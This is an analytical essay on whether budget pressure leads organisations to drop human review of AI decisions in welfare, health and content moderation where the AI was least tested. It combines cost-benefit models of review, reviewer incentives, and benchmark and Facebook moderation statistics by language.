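# Cost pressure and the loss of human review where AI is least tested

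## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Human review of artificial intelligence (AI) means a person examines a system's output and can change it, either before it takes effect or on appeal. Welfare ministries, health insurers, hospitals and aid agencies use AI to sort applications, flag suspected fraud, estimate how much care a patient needs and suggest treatment. Human review is the most commonly proposed safeguard where the stakes are high, according to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing. It is also expensive, because it takes up experts' working hours.

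Critics have long complained that the people with the least power get the fewest hours of human review. Kevin De Liban, a former legal aid lawyer who leads the American watchdog group TechTonic Justice, says in The Star's *Trump's AI push raises red flags for poorest Americans* that automation arrives "first and most perniciously" in the communities least able to fight back. The Nation's *We All Hate AI*, an opinion piece, calls the human touch a luxury good.

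A narrower version of the complaint is that pressure to save money leads organisations to run AI with the least human review in the settings that differ most from those where developers trained and evaluated it. People in these settings are often poor, but wealth alone doesn't determine how closely a person's case resembles the test cases. A poor tenant in Chicago who fills in a standard form may closely resemble them, while a rich patient with a rare disease may resemble none of them.

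The narrower claim contains three propositions, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

1. Cost pressure reduces human review.
2. Review is thinnest where evaluation coverage is poorest, meaning where the tests included the fewest cases like those the system now handles.
3. Thin review and poor coverage together cause harm that review would have prevented.

Officials sometimes openly cite cost as a reason to give up human review. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the US Department of Agriculture, in October 2026 called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. Rojas was talking about IT work, not benefit decisions, and wanted software agents to have minimal privileges under continuous monitoring. His remark shows one manager basing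 the level of review on the budget. The policing study gives a reason to expect the same reasoning elsewhere. Checking an analysis properly takes the time and expertise that the buyer hoped to free, so the promised savings arrive only as oversight is relaxed.

Survey answers suggest that human review is common. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment from Britain's data-protection regulator, cites government research in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67 per cent reported significant checking and only 2 per cent reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported and count organisations, not decisions, so a company that checks its AI-written marketing copy but never reviews the applications its AI refuses could truthfully say that it checks outputs.

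The proposition about harm is the hardest to establish. It requires evidence that a reviewer would have noticed the error and had the power to correct it. It also requires a fair comparison, which in places with few doctors may be between AI and no care at all.

### The terms

The *deployer* is the organisation that puts a system to use. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) take the word from the European Union's AI Act and distinguish the deployer from the provider, which develops the system. A hospital that buys triage software is the deployer.

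*Cost pressure* is a budget cut, savings target, financial penalty or staff shortage that makes human review expensive to keep. A clinic that loses one of its two nurses is under cost pressure, and so is an American state facing the new rules for SNAP, the federal food-assistance programme. According to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, most states with payment error rates of 6 per cent or more will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15 per cent of benefit costs, and the national error rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 per cent. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have already invested in AI that flags possible problems. This investment does not in itself reduce human review, since a flag may lead a caseworker to check a file she would otherwise have left alone.

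*Wrongful denial* means refusing or cutting a benefit, treatment or aid that a person is entitled to, such as when an insurer will not pay for a wheelchair that its policy covers.

Human review means that a person checks a machine's decision and can change it, as when a bank clerk rereads a loan application that the software has rejected. The clerk's power to approve the loan anyway is the *override*. A person can be present without that power. Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, told The Star that a nurse's computer cut her daily home help from eight hours to five in 2016, and that the nurse did not make the decision. A reviewer who has the override may still fail to use it because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, such as when drivers follow a navigation app down a closed road. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI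 Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list this bias among the reasons an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight.

Four more terms concern testing. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it handles in use, as when a dictation app built on London voices goes on sale in Glasgow. *Evaluation coverage* is how far the tests include the languages, people, tasks and working conditions of actual use. A driving test held only on dry roads at noon has poor coverage of winter driving. *Local validation* means testing a system on cases from the place that will use it, such as running an X-ray reader on a hospital's own films from last year, for which the diagnoses are known. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) asks health administrators in sub-Saharan Africa to demand such evidence, along with a route for human override,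 before they adopt autonomous diagnostic agents. In a *shadow trial*, the system produces results on live cases while people still make every decision. A housing office might let software rank applicants for three months while staff keep allocating flats by hand, and then compare the software's rankings with the staff's allocations.

A Latin American child-welfare model is an example of poor coverage. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe an audit of it that their organisation, Eticas, completed in 2020 and the commissioning bodies never released. The model uses 280 variables and data about 3.9 million children to produce monthly priority lists for local childhood offices. It scores 16- and 17-year-olds and children without parental information, although its developers left both groups out of training and testing.

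Coverage was also weak for children the developers did include, because the headline test did not match the way offices used the scores. The reported figure, 0.94 out of 1, measured how well the model ranked children across all alert thresholds. At the threshold that triggered an alert, the model flagged 73 per cent of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families.

### Four forms of review

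"A human checks it" can describe very different arrangements. Suppose an agency's software issues 1,000 denials a week and 40 of them are wrong.

Under review of every case, a person must approve each denial before it goes out, so a careful reviewer could in principle catch all 40 errors. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate. They contrast the gate with a switch, a person who can step in but whose action the system doesn't need in order to run.

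Under review of a sample, a supervisor might read 50 of the 1,000 denials, chosen at random. On average she will find two of the errors each week, and in about one week out of eight she will find none. Over several months the sample gives a good estimate of the error rate, which the agency can use to repair the system, but it does little for the other 38 people wrongly denied in an average week. Some deployers instead review cases that meet a trigger, such as a high risk score. This concentrates effort, but reviewers don't read the cases the system failed to flag, including those of children whom the child-welfare model wrongly scored as safe.

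When decisions are reviewed only on appeal, the person affected has to start the review. If one in ten of those wrongly denied appeals, the agency can correct at most four of the 40 errors. European data-protection law gives people the right to human intervention when a fully automated decision has serious effects. An older ICO text quotes guidance that the reviewer must have "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". This right helps only people who know there is something to contest. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* describes patients who receive a clinical result without learning that AI was involved.

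*LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for language-model applications, uses the term "ceremonial review" for cases where a person signs off without scrutiny, and reports repeated warnings that overloaded reviewers fall into this. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, imagine a lender whose human reviewer handles some 300 AI proposals a day, or about one every 96 seconds of an eight-hour shift. Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give a hiring example in which the AI may misjudge applicants whose first language is not English, and the overseers have too many applicants and too little time to notice. Under *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), from the ICO, a British regulator, a decision without meaningful human involvement is "solely automated", so a signature alone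 would not count as review.

A high acceptance rate does not prove that reviewers are approving outputs without checking them. Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, describes a hypothetical clinic where staff accept 99 per cent of a chatbot's low-risk suicide assessments, and treats the figure as a sign that the chatbot works autonomously in practice. But if 99 per cent of the assessments were right, a diligent clinician would accept about as many. Telling careful review from automatic approval requires rechecking cases where the human agreed with the machine, and Darapaneni and colleagues recommend auditing a sample of these.

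An agency can cut review without abolishing it, which complicates the claim about cost. It can review a sample of cases instead of every case, or only appeals instead of a sample. It can also keep the same reviewers and double their queue, which a count of organisations with "a human in the loop" would not show.

### Testing and review as a grid

Testing and review can vary independently, which gives four combinations. The examples are invented.

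| | A person reviews the output | Nobody reviews the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests covered cases like these** | A city hospital tests a mammogram reader on its own patients. A radiologist also reads every scan. | A postal service tests an address reader on local handwriting. The machine then sorts letters alone. |
| **Tests left out cases like these** | A refugee clinic tries a symptom checker in a language its makers never tested. A nurse examines every patient herself. | A rural benefits office uses software tested on printed payslips to reject handwritten farm receipts. No one reads the rejections. |

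A prudent deployer would drop review where tests have found few errors and keep it where tests have not shown how often the AI makes errors. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes one such method for AI agents, which divides outputs between automatic acceptance and human review to reach a target reliability at the lowest oversight cost. Its guarantee holds only for the kind of work in the evaluation. A deployer who uses the same settings for a different kind of work still saves on review but may miss the reliability target.

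The claim is that cost pressure leads deployers to leave poorly tested AI systems without human review more often than well-tested ones. A list of scandals involving poorly tested systems without review, however long, cannot establish this, because the claim compares the proportion of each group that goes without review. If deployers leave 30 of every 100 systems in each group without review, the claim is false, although the poorly tested systems may still do a great deal of damage.

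Some evidence also goes against the idea that AI spreads fastest where it has been tested least. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* found that real-world use of such models still heavily favours patients in high-income countries. For disadvantaged groups, the models no longer outperformed human practitioners, though they did not do significantly worse.

### Why a correlation would not settle the matter

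If a good survey did find the least review in the places with the poorest coverage, poverty could explain both. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* observes that clinics serving poor, rural or marginalised patients often lack complete data, informatics staff and the means to audit. A clinic like that has few records on which to test a model and few people to check its output, whether or not anyone has recently cut its budget. Maternal health has the same problem worldwide. *Artificial intelligence for predicting and preventing adverse pregnancy outcomes* reports that researchers have validated fewer than 15 per cent of prediction models on a new population, and have very rarely done so in low-resource settings, where 94 per cent of maternal deaths occur.

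Human review can also affect testing. When reviewers correct a system, they leave a record of its mistakes, which evaluators need. If an office stops reviewing, it stops producing these records, so its test coverage stays poor.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard would object to treating scarce testing capacity as a given. They count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems across the Global South in a decade, which they attribute to the absence of anyone who requires or pays for them. Capacity, they argue, develops when there is funded demand for it. If they are right, the decision to save money may explain the limited testing as well as the limited human review. That would broaden the claim and change the remedy, since restoring reviewers would not fix the shortage of testing.

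Comparisons over time are more informative than a snapshot. The best evidence would come from comparing one office before and after a cut, with the same software throughout, or from comparing similar offices where only one faced a penalty. The SNAP rules may allow something close to the second comparison, because a state just above the 6 per cent line can face a bill that a state just below it avoids.

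### What rule-based systems can and cannot show

Much of the evidence from welfare offices concerns *rule-based systems*, software that applies rules written by people, such as a ticket machine that charges the child fare to anyone under sixteen. A learned model derives its own patterns from past cases, as the child-welfare model did. Advocates often group the two together. TechTonic Justice's *Inescapable AI* uses a broad definition of AI and traces today's tools to decades of older automation. That definition suits a study of how institutions treat poor people, but it means the report's totals don't count learned models alone.

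Rule-based cases are good evidence about the incentive to remove staff, because the wages saved and the temptation to treat an unchecked result as final are the same whichever kind of software replaces the caseworker. The Nation recounts how Michigan, short of cash, automated its search for unemployment-insurance fraud in 2013 and demanded repayment without human review of the findings, and neither step depended on machine learning.

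Evidence about failures under distribution shift has to come from learned models themselves, because they go wrong differently from rule-based software. A bad rule fails in the same way for everyone it fits, and a lawyer or programmer can find and read the faulty line, which a learned model doesn't have. In the child-welfare audit, the model gave heavy weight to maternal mental disability although almost no mother in the training data had one, so its scores for such families had almost no data behind them. A caseworker would have seen only a score that looked like all the others. Xu stresses that the outputs of generative models can also vary and that their reasoning is hard to inspect, so approving one answer is a poor guide to the next.

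## Economic theory: when an organisation stops paying for human review

A deployer saves money by dropping human review if the review costs more than the damage it prevents, counting only the damage that the deployer has to pay for. Suppose each review costs *c*. The system gets a share *p* of cases wrong, the reviewer corrects a share *d* of those errors, and each uncorrected error does damage worth *L*. Reviewing one case then prevents *p* × *d* × *L* of damage on average. Only a share *s* of the damage comes back to the deployer, as compensation, penalties, repeat work or lost customers. A deployer that wants to minimise its costs therefore keeps review when

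*c* < *s* × *p* × *d* × *L*

For society as a whole *s* is 1, because somebody bears every dollar of the loss.

In a hypothetical benefits office, a review costs $6, the software gets 2 per cent of cases wrong, reviewers correct half of the errors and a wrong decision does $2,000 of damage. Each review prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $20 of damage. If the office bears 10 per cent of the damage, the review is worth $2 to it. Dropping the review saves the office a net $4 a case but leaves society $14 worse off.

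Suppose the office starts using the software on farm workers, whom the developer's standard test, or benchmark, left out, and the software gets 10 per cent of their cases wrong. A review of one of these cases is worth $100 to society and $10 to the office. An office that knew the error rate would pay the $6 for a review. An office that relied on the benchmark's 2 per cent error rate would still value a review at $2 and drop it. If the farm workers' cases need a specialist who costs $30 a case, the office drops review even when it knows the true error rate.

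| Cases | Error rate | Cost of a review | Worth to society | Worth to the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like those in the tests | 2% | $6 | $20 | $2 |
| Farm workers | 10% | $6 | $100 | $10 |
| Farm workers, specialist needed | 10% | $30 | $100 | $10 |

Dividing *c* by *s* × *d* × *L* gives the error rate above which review is worth its cost. For a $6 review, that rate is 0.6 per cent for society and 6 per cent for the office, so at any error rate in between, the office drops a review that society would want. A better AI model can lead the office to do this. If an upgrade halves the error rate in farm workers' cases to 5 per cent, a review is still worth $50 to society but only $5 to the office, which knowingly drops it because it costs $6. Sometimes dropping review is also right for society. If a review costs $30, society's threshold is 3 per cent, so having a specialist reread decisions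 that are 98 per cent right would cost more than it saves.

Cost pressure can affect the rule in two ways. A staff shortage raises *c* because each hour of review takes time from other urgent work. A savings target makes a dollar saved this year count for more than a dollar of compensation paid later. If the office's manager counts each dollar spent on review as two, the $6 review of a farm worker's case counts as $12 and is no longer justified by the $10 it would save.

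With wrongful denials, *s* can even fall below zero. An office that wrongly refuses a benefit keeps the money, so the error leaves it better off unless enough people appeal. When *s* is negative, no error rate is high enough to give the office a financial reason to look for these mistakes.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, derive a fuller version of the rule, in which the reviewer also has to redo each case where she finds an error and may get it wrong herself. They prove that under such a rule, a tiny difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can move her from checking the AI's output to passing it on unread. Factories have long used a similar threshold. Baudin (2017) describes the "tipping point" that the quality-control theorist W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986, at which a manufacturer should switch from inspecting nothing to inspecting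 everything. Both results suggest that a modest budget cut could end review in an office already close to the threshold.

### What ignorance of the error rate does

The farm workers lost their review because the office applied a benchmark figure to people the benchmark didn't cover. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) explains why an average score tends to understate the errors that users meet. He compares an AI model's knowledge to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres, where long spans are dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but people crossing spend 80 per cent of the walk on the long one, so the average span they are on at any point is 6.8 metres. In his main model, where gaps in knowledge fall at random, the expected error is twice the figure calculated from the typical gap.

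Doubling the benefits office's 2 per cent would raise the value of a review to $4, still too little for the office to keep it. Gans's users also behave differently from the office. They bear the whole loss from a bad answer and know they can't see where the long spans are, so they may be too cautious and refuse the tool altogether, even for tasks it does well.

A shortage of testing therefore leads to a shortage of review only if the deployer also treats the benchmark as if it applied locally. If the office thought the error rate for farm workers was equally likely to be 2 per cent or 10 per cent, it would expect 6 per cent, and a review would be worth exactly the $6 it costs. If it thought the higher rate even slightly more likely, it would keep reviewing.

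The office could also estimate the error rate by reviewing the first 200 farm workers' cases, which would cost $1,200. The reviewers would correct about ten errors if the rate were 10 per cent and about two if it were 2 per cent. An office that expects thousands of such cases has good reason to spend this money if it bears enough of the loss from errors to act on the result.

### The opposite prediction

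A deployer that knows its system's error rates and bears the cost of its errors should remove human review first where tests have shown the system to be reliable, and last where nobody has tested it. Much of the economics of automation recommends this, which is the reverse of the claim that cost pressure removes review where AI is least tested. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) derives a cost-minimising level of automation that falls as failures become more likely or more severe, and as human oversight becomes cheaper. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) assumes that when the system becomes less reliable, for example because of distribution shift, the expected cost of automating risky cases rises more than the expected cost of automating safe ones. A manager who noticed the drop in reliability would send the risky cases to people.

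*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a further reason to keep people on the hard cases. The savings from a more accurate system grow roughly in line with its accuracy, while the cost of each further improvement rises steeply. A firm can therefore do best by accepting less than full accuracy and paying people to handle the remaining work. If the system needs new local data to work well in an unfamiliar setting, the firm should accept lower accuracy there and keep more people.

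Manufacturers already behave like this. Baudin writes that they accept parts from trusted suppliers without inspection and inspect every unit from suppliers they don't yet trust. But a manufacturer that lets a bad part through may have to scrap its own product, so its *s* is close to 1, whereas a benefits office faces no such loss when it wrongly refuses a farm worker.

Results from regulated firms show that the amount of review depends heavily on the deployer's obligations. *The Checking Problem* (2026) set a tolerable error rate in advance, and reviewers had to meet it. When a tool gave no sign of its confidence, they had to review 100 per cent of its output because they had no basis for skipping anything. Requiring the tool to cite sources and state its confidence cut this to 49 per cent, and the error rate stayed within the limit on new data in 17 of 20 configurations. Because of the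 limit, reviewers had to check more when they knew less about the output. The benefits office has no such limit, so it can assume the benchmark figure applies where it lacks knowledge of its own.

Low wages also support the opposite prediction. In a country where a clerk can check a decision for $1, review starts to pay at an error rate of 1 per cent, and even an office that believed the 2 per cent benchmark would keep it. This holds only if a clerk can do the checking. A country with low wages may have very few radiologists, and where other patients are waiting, each hour a radiologist spends on review is taken from them. Weak courts can also cancel the advantage of low wages, since at an *s* of 2 per cent the $1 check is worth only 40 cents to the office.

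### Catalini, Hui and Wu's model

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives the most detailed argument that organisations will deploy AI without checking it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. The paper orders tasks from the easiest to automate to the hardest. In its model, the cost of automating a task is the task's difficulty divided by the available computing power, and a firm automates the task when this cost is below the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. As computing power grows, the cost falls and firms automate more tasks.

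The cost of verifying a task is instead the reviewer's wage multiplied by the time until the outcome is known, divided by the reviewer's experience. That time can be milliseconds for a programming error or years for a bad investment. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome. The firm verifies only if the cost is below its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for a check. With a wage of 20, a delay of 2 and experience of 10, in arbitrary units, verification costs 4, so a firm with a budget of 5 checks the work. If experience falls to 5, the cost rises to 8 and the firm stops checking.

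The two tests divide tasks into four zones:

- *Safe industrial*: cheap to automate and affordable to verify.
- *Runaway risk*: cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.
- *Human artisan*: expensive to automate but affordable to verify.
- *Pure tacit*: too expensive to automate or to verify.

Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to verify. If machines can cheaply do 70 per cent of tasks and people can affordably verify 40 per cent, the gap is 30 percentage points. This can understate the danger, because some of the verifiable tasks may not yet be cheap to automate. If a quarter of them aren't, only 30 per cent of all tasks are both cheap to automate and affordable to verify. The runaway-risk zone, where tasks are cheap to automate but not affordable to verify, then covers 40 per cent.

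The gap widens over time because more computing power makes automation cheaper but not human verification. Automation also removes the junior work through which people gain experience, so fewer people later become experts and verification becomes more expensive.

Catalini and colleagues use liability to explain why a firm would use a system that it can't afford to check. In their model, the firm chooses the verification budget that minimises its spending on checks plus the losses it expects to pay for when unchecked output fails. The price it pays per unit of such failure corresponds to *s* in the benefits office. As this price approaches zero, the best budget falls to the lowest feasible level, and the firm automates every task that the system can do more cheaply than a worker, while other people bear the losses. Catalini and colleagues expect experts to go where failure is costly to the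 deployer, such as health care, finance and defence, and to be missing where harm is spread across many people and enforcement is weak.

The result depends on three assumptions. The first is that only human time and experience can make verification reliable. In the model, firms can use AI to check AI, which lowers the measured cost, but the checker shares the blind spots of the system it checks. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring tools that revealed errors sooner would also narrow the gap.

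The argument also relies on experts' wages rising faster than their efficiency. If doubling experience more than doubles the wage, expert checking becomes more expensive as experts improve. If the wage rises by less, expert checking gets cheaper, and one force that pushes difficult tasks into the runaway-risk zone disappears.

The assumption about liability matters most, because without it the firm would pay for more verification. It is also hard to reconcile with the formula for the cost to verify. Catalini and colleagues say that slow feedback makes verification expensive because the reviewer remains responsible for the outcome for years. But where nobody can hold the deployer responsible, the reviewer has little responsibility either, and the firm should have to pay only for the minutes she spends reading. It would skip review because it gains nothing from it, even though it could easily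 afford it.

The model is pure theory, and the part about liability is only a sketch, with the full treatment left to a later version. The model also has no variable for evaluation coverage. Its tasks differ in how hard they are to automate and how quickly errors come to light, and an untested setting need not be unusual in either respect. In welfare and aid, it is plausible that errors in untested settings take longer to come to light, because a person wrongly refused may give up without the error ever being found. Low wages make verification cheaper, but they also delay automation, because a machine has to undercut a cheaper worker.

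### Paying reviewers to pay attention

The rule so far treats *d*, the share of errors a reviewer corrects, as fixed, but *d* depends on how carefully the reviewer chooses to read. Huang and colleagues show that a perfectly rational worker may skip checks her employer would want, because she makes the effort while the employer bears most of the loss.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that paying reviewers for correct answers becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Suppose a reviewer needs to expect at least $1 in extra pay to read a case carefully, and careful reading catches half of the errors. If the AI is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, careful reading raises her chance of submitting a correct answer by only one percentage point, so the bonus for a correct answer must be at least $100. The organisation has to pay it on almost every case, because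 most answers would be correct anyway. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.2 per cent, the bonus must be at least $1,000. Paying only for answers that are spot-checked doesn't help, since the bonus has to grow as the checks become rarer.

When pay rises in a straight line with accuracy, it must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. Yin and colleagues show that the minimum pay also rises as *p* falls under any other scheme based only on accuracy, although their lower limit for such schemes rises much more slowly. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, that limit grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*, so a fall in *p* from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent raises it by about 60 per cent, compared with tenfold for straight-line pay. Their analysis assumes the office can't fine a reviewer for a missed error, which would be a cheaper way to get her attention. The office could also reward her for catching errors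 it has planted.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes three ways firms may respond when human attention becomes too expensive: delay adopting the AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. The article draws on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who first described the paradox. In a related model from Fahn, Li and Sun's *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (2026), AI makes passable work so easy that high effort becomes expensive to reward, and firms replace well-paid, demanding jobs with badly paid, undemanding ones. If an office did this to its reviewers, their review would become increasingly ceremonial.

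The incentive problem alone would make review hardest to sustain where the AI is most accurate, which is often where developers have tested it best. For farm workers' cases, where the AI's error rate is 10 per cent, a $20 bonus would be enough. But reviewers often receive all cases in one queue. If 95 of every 100 cases are familiar and five are farm workers', and the reviewer can't tell them apart, the average error rate is 2.4 per cent and she needs a bonus of about $83. At any lower bonus, she skims the farm workers' files along with the rest. Knowledge at Wharton notes that oversight costs less when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. A separate queue for unfamiliar cases could therefore help, if the office knows which cases are unfamiliar.

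### Where the predictions differ

In the informed-deployer theory, organisations know their error rates and pay for their errors, whereas in the cost-shifting theory they trust a headline score and others bear most of the damage. Both theories predict that some review will disappear after a budget cut, so a fall in the total number of reviews doesn't show which theory is right.

The choice of which cases lose human review can distinguish an informed deployer from a cost-shifting one. An informed deployer would start with the work where its tests found the fewest errors. A cost-shifting deployer would start where reviewers are most expensive, or where the people affected are least able to make the deployer pay for errors, whatever the tests showed. If those people also tend to be the ones the tests left out, human review is lost where the AI is least tested, even though the deployer never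 considered testing.

An office's response to a bad test result also helps show why it dropped review. If it did so only because it trusted the benchmark, it should restore review when a local test finds an error rate of 10 per cent. But if the office bears less than 6 per cent of the loss, a $6 review still costs it more than it saves, so the result gives it no reason to change. If offices ignored such results, that would suggest liability is the problem, and more testing alone would not restore review.

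A change in liability allows a similar comparison. If a court makes the office pay a larger share of the damage while the software stays the same, the cost-shifting theory predicts more review. An office that already bore the full loss would have no reason to change. The theory also predicts that the office will assign reviewers to the errors it now pays for, so a penalty for overpayments would lead it to review approvals but not refusals.

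If organisations are informed and pay for their errors, routine checks that a clerk can do should be more common in countries where clerks earn less. If deployers in those countries drop even $1 checks on systems that nobody has tested locally, the price of review can't be the main reason.

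## Statistics on where AI is tested and where people check it

Most counts of AI tests come from medicine, and most counts of the people who check AI come from social media. Few sources give both counts for the same system.

### Which languages and patients the tests include

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is one of the broadest benchmarks for health chatbots. It has 5,000 conversations in 49 languages, and 262 doctors who have practised in 60 countries helped write the grading criteria. An even split would give each language about 100 conversations, and a dangerous error that a chatbot makes in 2 per cent of cases could by chance not appear in any of them. Language models also wrote most of the conversations, so a good score is weak evidence of how a chatbot will perform with real patients, who may forget symptoms or switch between languages.

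AfriMed-QA (2025) has about 15,000 medical questions from more than 60 medical schools in 16 African countries. It covers diseases and treatments that rarely appear on American exams. But the questions are in English, so a model could score well without ever having been tested on a patient who speaks only Hausa.

Little health technology supports African languages. Hu, Oppong and colleagues, in *Natural Language Processing Technologies for Public Health in Africa*, found 54 academic studies on the subject published between 2013 and October 2024. Most of the continent's more than 2,000 languages had no support, and even Yoruba, Igbo and Zulu had little. Eight of the studies tried to measure an effect on health, and two found a benefit.

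Most of the tools in this sample were prototypes, and only one, a chatbot about vaccine hesitancy, was in full use. The numbers are bleak, but they do not show untested systems running without review, because the untested tools were mostly not deployed. However, people can ask general-purpose chatbots medical questions in Igbo whether or not anyone has built or tested a health tool in that language.

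Tests on real cases are scarce even in well-studied settings. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi et al., 2025) reviewed 519 studies and found that only 5 per cent used data from real patient care. There is also no agreed list of what to test. *Standardizing and Scaffolding Health Care AI-Chatbot Evaluation* (Hua and Xia) combined 11 existing frameworks into one with 271 questions, of which 21 per cent concern safety, privacy and fairness.

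The people who could test a system are often the same people who could review its output. For *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, Wong (2026) interviewed 21 health-AI researchers and entrepreneurs in 13 countries. They described a shortage of local experts and a reliance on foreign ones, and one described a model that was 99 per cent accurate but had little practical use. All of them came from projects with the same Canadian funder, with at most three from any country, so the interviews can't show how common these problems are.

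### How far accuracy falls

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 system card (2025) gives scores on human translations of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. GPT-4o answered about 89 per cent of questions correctly in English and 62 per cent in Yoruba. A later model, o1, scored about 92 per cent in English and 75 per cent in Yoruba, narrowing the gap from 27 percentage points to 17.

GPT-4o got 11 per cent of the English questions wrong and 38 per cent of the Yoruba ones, while o1 got 8 and 25 per cent wrong. Both models made more than three times as many errors in Yoruba. Newer models have since outperformed both, but the difference between languages still matters for human review. If errors fall at the same pace in both languages, a deployer that bears little of the harm from them may eventually find review too expensive in either language, while Yoruba speakers still receive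 three times as many wrong answers as English speakers.

Exam scores don't directly measure harm. A model that does worse on a translated law question may still give sound advice about a fever, and one that does well on the exam may misinterpret a patient's description of pain.

### Facebook's moderators and errors by language

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, requires the largest social media companies to publish reports on content moderation twice a year, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The reports must give the number of human moderators and the accuracy of automated moderation for each of the EU's 24 official languages.

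Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers January to June 2025. Software made 81 per cent of the 23.8 million removals of posts, excluding advertisements and sales listings. For each language, Meta gives an "automation overturn rate", the percentage of automatically removed content that it later restored.

| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users in main countries | Reviewers per million users | Automated removals overturned |
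|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 635 | 37.1 million (Germany and Austria) | 17 | 18.5% |
| Polish | 135 | 24.5 million | 5.5 | 9.7% |
| Slovak | 69 | 3.3 million | 21 | 9.8% |
| Croatian | 56 | 2.3 million | 24 | 6.8% |
| Latvian | 3 | 1.1 million | 2.7 | 10.2% |
| Estonian | 3 | under 1 million | more than 3 | 6.4% |
| Maltese | 1 | under 1 million | more than 1 | 24.7% |

German has 635 reviewers and Estonian has three. If the three Estonian reviewers each work 40 hours a week, they can cover at most 120 of the week's 168 hours, so at times none of them is working. But smaller languages don't always have fewer reviewers per user. Croatian and Slovak have more per user than German, while Polish, with over 24 million users, has about a third as many.

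The ratios are rough because the reviewers also cover Instagram and many people post in a language other than their country's main one. Meta also has about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for content such as nudity, which they can judge without knowing the language. The table leaves out Spanish and Portuguese because those teams also handle posts from outside Europe.

Across all 24 languages, those with more reviewers tend to have higher overturn rates. If review were thinnest where the software is least accurate, the opposite should hold. The correlation between the languages' rankings by reviewers and by overturn rate is 0.48, where 0 means the two rankings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. Maltese is an exception, with few reviewers and a high overturn rate, although a handful of reversals can change the rate a great deal in a language with few posts. Without Maltese, the correlation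 rises to 0.66.

Facebook's software may make fewer mistakes in small languages, perhaps because it removes only the most obvious violations there. But a shortage of reviewers could produce the same numbers. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 removals are mistakes in both German and Estonian. If Facebook reverses 180 of those mistakes in German and 60 in Estonian, the overturn rates are 18 and 6 per cent, although the software's error rate is the same in both. Meta cautions that some errors are never reversed and that some restored posts had been removed correctly.

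The number of reviewers Facebook lists for a language is only loosely connected to the share of removed content it restores. For example, it lists no reviewers for Irish, yet it restored 6.3 per cent of the Irish-language content that its software removed.

Meta tests its software before launch in something close to a shadow trial. The system records what it would have done to current posts, and people then assess its choices. How well this test measures performance in Estonian depends on the sample. Fewer than 1 million of Facebook's 263.6 million EU users are in Estonia, so a sample of 10,000 posts that mirrored that user base would include fewer than 40 from Estonia.

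### What other platforms report

An overturn rate also leaves out the harmful posts that the software missed. EU templates that took effect in July 2025 include two more measures. *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that broke the rules, and *recall* is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software caught. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first reports under these templates, from eight platforms. Facebook reported 100 per cent accuracy after rounding, 96 per cent precision and 52 per cent recall.

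These figures are compatible because most posts are harmless. If 1,000 of a million posts break the rules, software with Facebook's recall catches 520 and misses 480. At 96 per cent precision, it also flags about 22 harmless posts. It is wrong about 502 posts in total, so its accuracy is 99.95 per cent even though it misses almost half of the posts that break the rules. A welfare agency looking for rare wrongful denials could report equally high accuracy while missing a similar share of them.

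Only Facebook and Instagram gave these measures for all 24 languages. LinkedIn covered 22 and X seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, so their figures for Belgium, for example, mix Dutch with French. Pinterest reported by neither language nor country. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of posts. The missing figures are themselves a sign of poor evaluation coverage, since a company that does not know the language of a post can't tell how well its software handles that language.

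Trujillo and colleagues advise caution with all of these data because platforms often gave different numbers in their own reports than in the EU's public database of moderation decisions. Facebook and Instagram, for instance, reported extensive automation but labeled no decisions in the database as fully automated.

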